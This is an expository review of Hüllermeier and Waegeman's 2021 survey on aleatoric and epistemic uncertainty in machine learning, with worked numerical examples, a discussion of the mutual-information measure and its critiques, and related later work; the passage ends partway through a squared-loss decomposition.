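# Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning

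## The survey's question and the learning problem it assumes

Machine learning programs build predictors from past cases. For example, a program can use the records and diagnoses of a few thousand patients to produce a rule for diagnosing the next one. The rule's predictions are uncertain for two reasons. Patients with the same symptoms may have different illnesses by chance, and uncertainty that comes from chance is called aleatoric. The records may also include too few similar patients, and uncertainty that comes from such a lack of knowledge is called epistemic.

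In *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (2021), Eyke Hüllermeier, then at Paderborn University in Germany, and Willem Waegeman, of Ghent University in Belgium, defined the two kinds of uncertainty for machine learning and surveyed the methods intended to tell them apart. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2019, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it online on 8 March 2021 (volume 110, pages 457–506). A December 2025 review, also titled *Machine Learning*, still quotes the definitions word for word, but adds that physicists and machine learning researchers mean different things by "model".

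### A coin and a Swahili word

Many predictors report a probability along with each prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the use of probability, but they argue that a single probability distribution, the usual way to represent what a learning algorithm knows, is not enough to distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

They make the point with two questions that have the same two possible answers. Will a flipped coin land heads or tails? No further information would help, short of Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle. Even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities. Now take the Swahili word "kichwa": does it mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure, and may also put the chances at one half each, but a dictionary settles the matter at once. (It means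 head.)

Hüllermeier and Waegeman first define aleatoric uncertainty, in terms they acknowledge are rough, as the variability in an outcome that comes from inherently random effects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the best model. They then equate epistemic uncertainty with the part of the total uncertainty that additional information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty with the rest. Someone who already knew the true probabilities would have only aleatoric uncertainty about an outcome.

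A coin toss can involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Not knowing that probability is epistemic uncertainty, which many tosses will remove, but the result of the next toss will still be uncertain, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow a similar example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from limited data.

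Senge, Bösner and colleagues (2014), in *Reliable Classification*, an earlier paper that Hüllermeier co-wrote, showed how the difference disappears in an ordinary calculation. Let α be the probability that a coin lands heads. An informed learner knows that the coin is fair, so α is exactly 1/2. An ignorant learner treats every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally probable. To predict one toss, standard Bayesian inference averages over the candidate values, which for the ignorant learner gives

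$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Both learners announce one half. The calculation has averaged the ignorance out.

The two learners' predictions differ again once there are two tosses. The informed learner puts the probability of two heads at 1/4. The ignorant learner should put it at ∫α² dα = 1/3, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin favors heads. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), written for structural engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen regarded this kind of effect as the more important reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and an analyst who mistakes it for pure chance may miss the dependence. For example, two backup pumps of the same doubtful design are more likely to fail together than an analyst would calculate by treating their failures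 as independent.

### When the difference matters

Bayesians often argue that an agent who must decide immediately does not need to know whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may be irrelevant in such a case.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor puts the probability that a patient is ill at 0.2, and that the loss is 5 for leaving an ill patient untreated and 1 for treating a healthy one. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for treating and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for not treating, so the doctor should treat. The decision is the same whether 0.2 is a well-established rate or the average of the rates given by two rival theories, 0 and 0.4, because the expected loss depends only on the average.

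The doctor could instead wait and look up which theory is right. If the rate is 0, the doctor does not treat the patient and the loss is 0. If it is 0.4, treating is still the better choice, with a loss of 0.6. Since the theories are equally probable, the search lowers the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.3, so it is worth up to 0.5 units. If the rate were already known to be 0.2, the search would be worth nothing. A Bayesian can also do this calculation, but only by keeping track of both theories and their probabilities, because the figure 0.2 alone is not enough.

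Hüllermeier and Waegeman base their case for the distinction on situations like this, where an agent can refuse or delay a decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. One is classification with a reject option, where a program may decline to predict. This seems the weaker example, because a program can decline whenever its total uncertainty is high, without knowing the source. The distinction is useful only for deciding what to do next. As Senge and colleagues point out, a doctor who is uncertain because they know too little about a disease can consult the literature or ask a colleague.

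Active learning is a better example. The program chooses which new cases a human expert should label, and labels cost money. Labelling cases that are uncertain by chance is a poor use of that money, since one more label will hardly change the prediction. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, report experiments by Nguyen and others that support this. Choosing cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved the predictor more than choosing at random or by entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

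In some applications, a confident error can be fatal. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, open with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a system able to assign high uncertainty to that reading might have avoided the crash. This is a conjecture about a single case, but confident errors are well documented. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two images that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, misclassified while assigning probabilities of 83% and 88% to its answers.

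### Where the terms came from

The terms "aleatoric", relating to chance, and "epistemic", relating to knowledge, are older than machine learning. According to Gruber and colleagues, the philosopher Ian Hacking contrasted aleatoric probability, a stable frequency, with epistemic probability, a degree of belief, in his 1975 history of probability. Risk analysts later applied the two terms to uncertainty in their models. In a 1996 paper that the survey cites, Stephen Hora counted any knowledge about the system's behavior as relevant, including expert judgment and additional variables. Hora also warned that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen took a pragmatic approach, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. The label therefore depends on the model in use.

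Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that, to their knowledge, Senge and colleagues (2014) were the first in machine learning to explicitly motivate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier was a co-author of that paper. Senge and colleagues described a classifier that returns four numbers for each case, which add up to 1: a degree of preference for each of two classes, a degree of aleatoric uncertainty and a degree of epistemic uncertainty. They tested it on data about patients with chest pain. The terms had appeared in the field earlier, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also name Neil Lawrence, who gave the talk *What is Machine Learning?* in the Canary Islands in April 2012. The two attributions are compatible, because Lawrence used the terms and Senge and colleagues built a method around them.

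Deep learning popularized the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, a change that Bickford Smith and colleagues date to work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. In Kendall and Gal's paper, aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the neural network's parameters. When their network labeled each pixel of a street scene, aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to recognize. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model when data is plentiful, but that it cannot by itself identify inputs unlike anything in the training data.

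Hora used "knowledge" broadly, but by then its meaning had narrowed to knowledge of a network's parameters. Gruber and colleagues see the same narrowing in the survey. Their criticism fits the survey's treatment of neural networks better than its definitions, which also count uncertainty about the right type of model as epistemic.

### Inputs, hypotheses and risk

"The best model" has a definite meaning only once we specify which models are allowed and what makes one better than another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman specify both for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer.

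Each case consists of an input x, such as a patient's test results, and an outcome y, such as "ill" or "healthy". X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outcomes. The training data are N pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), usually assumed to be independent draws from one probability distribution P over inputs and outcomes together. The learner does not know P. A hypothesis h is a rule that assigns an outcome to every input, and the learner must pick one from a hypothesis space H, for example all straight lines.

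A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction given the true outcome. The simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss over everything that P can produce:

$$R(h) = \int_{X \times Y} \ell(h(x), y)\, dP(x, y).$$

Without P, the learner cannot compute this. What it can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the training data:

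$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk can differ greatly from risk when N is small. Suppose that half of all patients have a high value of some blood marker, and that 80% of them are ill, compared with 10% of the other half. Let H contain just two rules: "ill if the marker is high, otherwise healthy" and "always healthy". With the simple loss, the marker rule has a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and "always healthy" has a risk of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Now suppose the training data contain two patients with high markers and two with low, and all four are healthy. Given those marker values, the probability of this is about 3%. The marker rule then has an empirical risk of 0.5 and "always healthy" has an empirical risk of 0, so a learner that minimizes empirical risk picks the worse rule.

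In the survey's notation, ĥ is the rule the learner picks and h* is the rule in H with the lowest true risk. Data from more patients would soon correct the mistake, but no number of patients would bring the marker rule's risk below 0.15, because some people with the same marker value are ill and others are not.

However, the 15% risk is an average over patients. The marker rule errs on 20% of those with high markers and 10% of those with low ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman want the uncertainty of a prediction for one particular input, because a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result, not that of the test in general. The same problem arises when a program predicts a set of possible outcomes. Statisticians call a guarantee that the set contains the truth 90% of the time on average marginal coverage. This guarantee can hold even if the set contains the truth 95% of the time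 for nine tenths of the patients and 45% of the time for the rest. Conditional coverage is much stronger, since it requires 90% at practically every input.

All of these quantities assume that P stays the same. If someone swaps the coin halfway through a series of tosses, the earlier tosses no longer help to estimate the new coin's bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge this difficulty but set it aside. Gruber and colleagues think this leaves out too much, because in practice uncertainty also enters while people collect the data and after they deploy the predictor. If a hospital switches to a different blood test after training its predictor, P changes, and the risk it estimated under the old test may no longer apply to its patients.

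## Aleatoric, model and approximation uncertainty, and the role of the hypothesis space

A learner who knew the data distribution P exactly still could not predict every outcome. A real learner's hypothesis space may also exclude the best predictor, and limited training data may lead the learner to choose the wrong hypothesis from that space. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate these sources of uncertainty by comparing three predictors, f*, h* and ĥ.

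The pointwise Bayes predictor f* makes the best possible prediction at each input, given the true probabilities:

$$f^*(x) = \underset{\hat{y} \in Y}{\operatorname{argmin}} \int_Y \ell(y, \hat{y}) \, dP(y \mid x).$$

The pointwise Bayes predictor treats every input separately and ignores the hypothesis space H. The best prediction depends on the loss. If an outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, the best prediction is 0.9 under squared loss, (y − ŷ)², but 1 under a loss that only counts whether the prediction is right or wrong.

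The other two predictors must come from H, and they minimize the risk and the empirical risk respectively:

$$h^* = \underset{h \in H}{\operatorname{argmin}}\, R(h), \qquad \hat{h} = \underset{h \in H}{\operatorname{argmin}}\, R_{\text{emp}}(h).$$

Suppose the learner must predict the outcome for a new input x. The true distribution p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x) usually gives several outcomes a positive probability, which is the source of aleatoric uncertainty.

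h* may differ from f*, because H may not contain f*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman connect this gap to uncertainty about the right type of model to fit, which they call model uncertainty. They use "model" to mean the whole hypothesis space, such as all linear models, and warn in a footnote that other writers use the word for a single hypothesis. Under this definition, uncertainty about a neural network's parameters, which is what Kendall and Gal mean by epistemic uncertainty, would not count as model uncertainty.

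Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between h* and ĥ. The learner has only an estimate of h*, and how good that estimate is depends on the amount and quality of the training data. Model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty together make up epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier blood marker example, the marker rule is both f* and h*, so there is no model gap. The rule's risk of 0.15 is due to chance, and the extra 0.30 that the unlucky learner incurs by choosing "always healthy" is due to approximation.

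Much of the literature uses "approximation" in the opposite sense. In learning theory, the approximation error is the gap from f* to h*, and the estimation error is the gap from h* to ĥ (*Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). Gruber and colleagues note the conflict and write "estimation uncertainty" to avoid it. Waegeman has since adopted the learning theorists' usage. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use "approximation error" for the gap from the truth to the best predictor in H. Their "model uncertainty" is also broader than the survey's, since it includes the bias that regularization can cause even in a flexible network.

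### A worked example

The following example is an illustration that is not in the survey. The input x is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and otherwise 0. Predictions are numbers from 0 to 1, and the loss is squared. The training data hold six cases, with one outcome of 0 and one of 1 at each input. (This is an unlucky sample. With two cases at each input, it has a probability of about 0.6%.)

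Under squared loss, f* predicts the probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Its risk is 0.09, because the variance of the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at every input.

Suppose that H contains only straight lines. The probabilities rise and then fall by the same amount, so tilting the line in either direction makes the fit worse. The best line h* is therefore flat, at the average probability of 0.367, and its mean squared distance from f* is

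$$\frac{0.267^2 + 0.533^2 + 0.267^2}{3} = 0.142.$$

The average outcome in the training data is 0.5 at every input, so ĥ is a flat line at 0.5. Its squared distance from h* is (0.5 − 0.367)² = 0.018.

If H instead contains every lookup table, the learner can assign a separate value to each input, and the best hypothesis h* is f*. The learner still predicts 0.5 everywhere, because that is still the average in its data, and the squared distance from h* to ĥ is now 0.4² = 0.16.

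| | Straight lines | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Best hypothesis h* at x = 0, 1, 2 | 0.367, 0.367, 0.367 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Learned hypothesis ĥ at x = 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Aleatoric part of the risk | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Model part | 0.142 | 0 |
| Approximation part | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Risk of ĥ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Risk with unlimited data | 0.232 | 0.09 |

The predictions and the risk are the same in both columns, but the columns differ in how much of the avoidable loss, 0.16 in total, more data could remove. As the training set grows, the average outcomes approach the true probabilities and ĥ approaches h*. The risk of the lookup table then falls to 0.09, while the risk of the line falls only to 0.232, because no line fits better than the flat one at 0.367. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also distinguish variability that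 shrinks with more data from model bias that persists even with infinite data. Only a larger hypothesis space or better assumptions can reduce the bias.

The three parts add up exactly here, but they don't always. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for squared loss, which is that H is convex and h* lies in its interior, so that one can move slightly from h* towards ĥ or directly away from it and stay in H. Even then the sum holds only on average over the inputs. With straight lines, the three parts at x = 1 are 0.09, 0.284 and 0.018, which add up to 0.392, although the expected loss of predicting 0.5 there is only 0.25. The unlucky sample reduced the error at this input, because 0.5 is closer to 0.9 than 0.367 is. The error from the hypothesis space and the error from the data can thus partly cancel at a single input, which is a problem for the survey because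 it is concerned with the uncertainty of individual predictions.

### An error is not an uncertainty

Once P, H and the training data are given, each gap in the example is a fixed number, whether or not the learner knows its size, whereas uncertainty is a state of the learner. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for both. In the same sentence, they apply the term to the discrepancy between ĥ and h* and explain it as uncertainty about how well ĥ approximates h*.

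A learner can be uncertain even when the gap between ĥ and h* is zero. Suppose the learner with the lookup table sees ten cases at each input, and the outcome is 1 in one case at the first input, nine at the second and one at the third. Then ĥ equals h* exactly, but the learner cannot know this. If the true probability at x = 0 were 0.2, for example, one success in ten cases would still occur 27% of the time. Conversely, a learner may be sure of a prediction that is far from the truth.

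Later authors separate the two ideas. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, treats uncertainty, predictive performance and the spread of the data as separate quantities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, by Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), distinguishes objective risk (the expected loss under the true distribution) from subjective risk (the expected loss under the learner's own beliefs). The numbers in the table are all objective, and calculating them requires knowing P.

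A learner that estimates aleatoric uncertainty from its own predictions can get the split badly wrong. With unlimited data, the best line predicts 0.367 everywhere. If that were the true probability, the outcome would have a variance of 0.367 × 0.633 = 0.232, which is exactly the loss the learner observes. The learner therefore attributes all of its loss to chance, when chance accounts for only 0.09. Training several lines and comparing them would not help, because with unlimited data they would all agree. *JUCAL* (2026) describes this failure in ensembles, or groups of separately trained predictors, which typically count the error from an overly restricted hypothesis space as aleatoric uncertainty.

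### The price of a richer hypothesis space

Moving from lines to lookup tables removed the model part of the risk and increased the approximation part from 0.018 to 0.16. These two changes were about equal in size because the sample was unlucky. Averaged over all training sets with two cases at each input, the approximation part is 0.045 for the lookup table and at most 0.03 for the line. On average, the richer space therefore adds little more than 0.015 to the approximation part and removes 0.142 of model error. If the true probabilities lay almost on a line, the richer space would be the worse choice, because there would be hardly any model error to remove.

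*Statistical Learning Theory* presents this as a general trade-off in which a small function class underfits and a large one overfits. The trade-off is only a tendency, and neural networks are a well-known exception. Experiments in the thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) showed no such trade-off as networks became wider. Gruber and colleagues note that prediction error can fall again once a model has more parameters than training cases. They add that the connection between this phenomenon, called double descent, and uncertainty remains largely unexplored. The size of H is therefore a poor guide to the approximation uncertainty of a large network.

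### Version spaces

The hypothesis space also affects how uncertain the learner appears to be. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with version space learning, an idealized method in which all uncertainty is epistemic. The method assumes that each input has exactly one possible outcome, that the training data contain no errors, and that H contains f*. A hypothesis that makes even one mistake on the training data therefore cannot be the right one, and the learner discards it. The hypotheses that remain form the version space:

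$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N\}.$$

For a new input, the learner collects the predictions of every hypothesis in V. If they all agree, the prediction is certain; otherwise, the learner can only report the set of outcomes that remain possible. New data can shrink V but never enlarge it.

In the survey's illustration, each hypothesis is a rectangle in the plane that classifies points inside it as positive and points outside as negative. When the hypothesis space H contains only axis-parallel rectangles, the data determine the class of two of three new points, one positive and one negative. The same data determine the class of none of the three if H also contains tilted rectangles.

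The survey illustrates this point with a drawing, but a few coordinates can also show it. Let the training data be positive points at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a negative point at (5, 1). An axis-parallel rectangle that contains both positive points must contain the whole square between them, including (3, 1), so (3, 1) is certainly positive. A rectangle that also contained (7, 2) would have to contain the negative point (5, 1), so (7, 2) is certainly negative. The point (2, 5) could be either positive or negative, because the rectangle may or may not extend that far up.

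Neither conclusion holds if the rectangles can be tilted. A thin rectangle along the diagonal contains the two positive points but not (3, 1). Another, with one side running from (0, 0) to (7, 2), contains both positive points and (7, 2) but not (5, 1).

The learner restricted to axis-parallel rectangles is more certain because it assumes more, whether or not the assumption is true. If the true region is the thin diagonal rectangle, (3, 1) is negative, but the learner has no uncertainty that it is positive because every hypothesis in the restricted version space classifies it that way. Only a further observation can expose the mistake. If the learner observes that (3, 1) is negative, the version space becomes empty because no axis-parallel rectangle fits the data.

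### Assuming that the hypothesis space is right

Hüllermeier and Waegeman set model uncertainty aside for most of the survey and assume that the hypothesis space is correctly specified, meaning that it contains f*. They give two reasons. First, a learner would have to express model uncertainty as uncertainty about which of many candidate hypothesis spaces is right, and they do not consider such an analysis practically feasible. Second, they argue that every inference from data needs some assumptions, and that useful conclusions are difficult to draw without treating the model as valid.

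The claim about feasibility seems too strong when there are only a few candidates. Gruber and colleagues point out that the Akaike information criterion (AIC) can guide the choice of model even when no candidate is correct. AIC rewards fit and penalizes each parameter, with lower scores being better. In the worked example with ten cases at each input, with one, nine and one successes, lines score 43.4 and lookup tables 25.5, so AIC clearly favors lookup tables, the right space. But choosing a hypothesis space also takes data. With the original six cases, lines score 12.3 and lookup tables 14.3, so AIC favors the wrong space.

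Such a comparison also covers only the candidates on the list. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about Bayesian model averaging, which weights the predictions of several models from a specified collection. This leaves doubt about whether the collection contains an adequate model. The survey's pessimism looks justified for such open-ended doubt.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that flexible methods, such as neural networks and nearest-neighbor classification (which copies the outcomes of the most similar training cases), can represent such a wide range of functions that one can "safely" assume h* is equal or close to f*. Model uncertainty then essentially disappears, while approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially when data are sparse. For example, the lookup table has a model part of 0 and an approximation part of 0.16. Universal approximation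 theorems support the claim, but only for networks that are large enough, so whether the assumption is safe depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the problem.

Gruber and colleagues reject the claim. They argue that it assumes the data include all relevant features, measured without error, which is often untrue. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In the survey, f* is the best prediction from the recorded inputs, so a missing feature makes the outcome more random without creating a gap between f* and h*. Errors in the recorded outcomes are a stronger objection, because a learner trained on them may approach the wrong function no matter how flexible the learner is.

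The assumption also narrows what the survey means by epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as a lack of knowledge about f*, the perfect predictor, when they introduce the three sources, but as a lack of knowledge about h*, the best hypothesis within H, in their conclusion. The two descriptions agree only if H contains f*. Otherwise, under the later description, a learner that has found h* has no epistemic uncertainty, even though its predictions may be far from the best possible.

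They return to the problem at the end of the survey, where they acknowledge that misspecification is common in practice and should not be ignored. Part of the difficulty, they explain, lies in how methods such as that of Senge and colleagues score hypotheses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the observed data. These methods divide every likelihood by the highest one in H, so that the best hypothesis always counts as fully plausible, however badly it fits. Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggest leaving the plausibility π(h) unnormalized and using the gap

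$$1 - \sup_{h \in H} \pi(h)$$

as a sign of conflict between H and the data, and hence as a measure of model uncertainty.

This works well in version space learning. Once (3, 1) turns out negative, no axis-parallel rectangle is plausible and the gap jumps from 0 to 1. Noisy data need a different scale, because raw likelihoods are tiny even for a correct hypothesis. In the example with ten cases at each input, f* gives the observed sequence of outcomes a probability of only about 0.00006. If π were the raw likelihood, the gap would be almost 1 for both the lookup tables, which contain the truth, and the lines, which do not.

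## Whether epistemic uncertainty can be measured

An averaged prediction does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty has to use the learner's beliefs before averaging. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss representing these beliefs as a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over candidate probabilities. For a coin, it gives a weight to every possible value of α, the probability of heads.

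In the earlier coin example, one learner knows that the coin is fair and the other considers every bias equally probable (the uniform belief). Both predict heads with probability 1/2. So does a third learner, who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks both equally likely (the two-point belief).

### The mutual-information measure

The most widely used measure starts from entropy. In bits, the entropy of one toss is

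$$H(\alpha) = -\alpha \log_2 \alpha - (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The mutual-information measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the candidates:

$$I = H(\mathbb{E}[\alpha]) - \mathbb{E}[H(\alpha)].$$

The average entropy of the candidates serves as the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty about the toss that the learner would expect to still have after learning α. The total entropy minus this average, I, serves as the epistemic part. For the uniform belief, the total is 1 bit and the average is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, so I is about 0.28 bits.

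| Belief | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform over all biases | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always heads or always tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information is also how much the learner would learn about α, on average, from one toss. A single toss identifies the coin under the two-point belief, whereas a head under the uniform belief rules out only the coin that never lands heads.

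### Ignorance or disagreement

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Hüllermeier, object to these numbers. The uniform belief usually represents complete ignorance, and a learner who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities is less ignorant than that. Yet the two-point belief gets the highest possible score and the uniform belief scores only 0.28. The group concludes that mutual information measures conflict between candidates rather than ignorance. One of their requirements for a good measure is that epistemic uncertainty must be highest for the uniform belief.

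Other researchers see disagreement as the right thing to measure. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) describes mutual information as the disagreement among models about a prediction, and treats it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If every model makes the same prediction, mutual information is zero. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider both readings equally well grounded. They cite a 2024 Twitter exchange among Lisa Wimmer, David Holzmüller and Andreas Kirsch, whom they place in the disagreement camp. They also describe a different approach, which estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much training data lies near the input and gives no fixed answer for the coin.

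Which learner is worse off depends on what one wants to know. Under either belief, a guess about the next toss is wrong half the time. Learning α would cut the error rate to 0 under the two-point belief but only to 1/4 on average under the uniform belief, so the two-point learner has more to gain. But the uniform learner needs far more data to learn α, since even a hundred tosses of a roughly fair coin leave a margin of about ±0.1 around the estimate.

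Two of the requirements that Wimmer and colleagues propose also conflict with each other. One, in its strict form, is that epistemic uncertainty must rise whenever a belief spreads out around the same average. The other is that the uniform belief must score highest. Replacing each α in the uniform belief by 1 with probability α, and by 0 otherwise, gives the two-point belief, which is more spread out but has the same average of 1/2. Under the first requirement, the two-point belief must then score higher than the uniform belief, which contradicts the second. A weaker form of the first requirement only forbids a fall, so the two beliefs could tie. Wimmer and colleagues write that mutual information violates the spreading requirement, but their example also changes the average, from 0.7 to 0.5. When the average stays fixed, mutual information always rises with spread, because the entropy curve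 is strictly concave.

Several other measures rank the two beliefs in the same order as mutual information:

- The variance of α is 1/12 for the uniform belief and 1/4 for the two-point belief.
- In slides for a seminar, Hüllermeier describes a proposal by Sale and colleagues (2024) to measure how far one must move the probability to reach a belief with no epistemic uncertainty. On the scale of α, the average distance is 1/4 for the uniform belief and 1/2 for the two-point belief.
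- *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the variance of each outcome's probability by its mean and adds up half of each result, which gives 1/6 and 1/2.

Alamri and colleagues argue that such measures follow from the choice of loss and need no separate requirements. They derive mutual information from logarithmic loss and variance from squared loss. For the coin, however, switching between these losses does not change which belief scores higher.

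### Sets of candidates

The objection to mutual information assumes that a uniform distribution over hypotheses represents complete ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that any single distribution can do this. Probabilities must sum to one, so a distribution cannot make one hypothesis more plausible without making another less plausible. A set of hypotheses, as used in version space learning, can gain a member without affecting the others, and a larger set represents greater ignorance.

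A uniform distribution also depends on the choice of scale. The survey illustrates this with a cube whose side is known only to be between 1 and 2 cm. A uniform distribution over the side gives a 50% probability that the side is below 1.5 cm, which is the same as the volume being below 3.375 cm³. A uniform distribution over the volume, from 1 to 8 cm³, gives a probability of only 34% for the same event. Someone who knows nothing more about the side knows nothing more about the volume, so it is hard to see why either distribution should represent ignorance.

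Nor, they argue, is the entropy of the second-order distribution itself a good measure, because it ignores where the probability lies. A belief that α is near 0 or 1 can have the same entropy as a belief that α is near 1/2. (Their example contains a slip, since one of its two curves has an area of 2 and so is not a probability density. Swapping the left and right halves of the other curve, 12(α − 1/2)², gives a valid pair.)

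For the three coin beliefs, the sets of possible α are {1/2}, the whole interval from 0 to 1, and {0, 1}. The uniform belief now has the largest set, as Wimmer and colleagues would want. But many methods use convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. The smallest convex set containing 0 and 1 is the whole interval, so the two-point belief would also count as complete ignorance.

Sets also make learning harder. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an objection from Daniel Lassiter (2020) that a learner who expresses complete ignorance as the set of all priors, or starting distributions, cannot learn anything. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. A prior worth s imaginary tosses, with a share t of heads, then predicts heads with probability

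$$\frac{st + 7}{s + 10}.$$

If s has no upper limit, the predictions in the set still range from almost 0 to almost 1, and a million tosses would not change that. Fixing s at 2 narrows the range to between 0.58 and 0.75. But this excludes in advance priors that change slowly with data, so the learner no longer starts from complete ignorance.

### How accurate the measure is

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the reducible part of uncertainty as the fall in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, and argues that mutual information only estimates it. Under the uniform belief, the estimate is 0.28 bits. The actual reduction is 0 if the coin is fair, because unlimited tosses leave the entropy at 1 bit, and 1 bit if the coin has two heads. The estimate is an average over all the coins that the learner considers possible, so it may be far off for the actual coin.

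Bickford Smith and colleagues tested mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, using models simple enough to calculate exactly, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The estimate could be badly wrong with few observations, but the error shrank as data accumulated. Mutual information was closer to how much the learner would actually learn about the model's parameters from the next observation. They suggest that this is why it is useful for choosing which cases to label, where only the next few labels matter. In their active-learning experiments, choosing cases by mutual information produced better predictors than choosing them by total entropy, although total entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run reduction.

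Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate is also unreliable. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images. Adding training images does not change how noisy the images are, yet in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post by Kirchhof and colleagues on the ICLR Blogposts site, reports that Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods they tested. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the cases in exactly the same order.

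Part of this correlation may be simple arithmetic. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates add up to the total entropy, so when a classifier gives one of two classes an average probability of 99%, the total is only 0.08 bits and both estimates must be small. Easy cases therefore score low on both. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, a task that researchers usually assign to epistemic uncertainty.

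In later experiments, Jiménez and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which the aleatoric estimate was too high where the epistemic estimate was too low.

### Errors that all the candidates share

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error: even the best predictor in the hypothesis space falls short of the truth.
- Estimation bias: training leads, on average, to something other than that best predictor. One cause is regularization, which favors smoother or simpler predictors.
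- Data uncertainty: a different training sample would have produced a different predictor.
- Procedural uncertainty: random choices during training, such as a network's initial weights, produce different predictors from the same data.
- Distributional uncertainty: the cases that the predictor meets in use follow a different distribution from the training data.

If the distribution stays the same, the other four sources correspond to parts of the expected loss. Let f be the true average outcome, f̂ the trained predictor, and f̄ the average of f̂ over all datasets and training runs. For squared loss, the expected loss at an input x is

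$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - \hat{f}(x))^2\right] = \sigma^2(x) + \left(f(x) - \bar{f}(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left(\hat{f}(x)\right).$$

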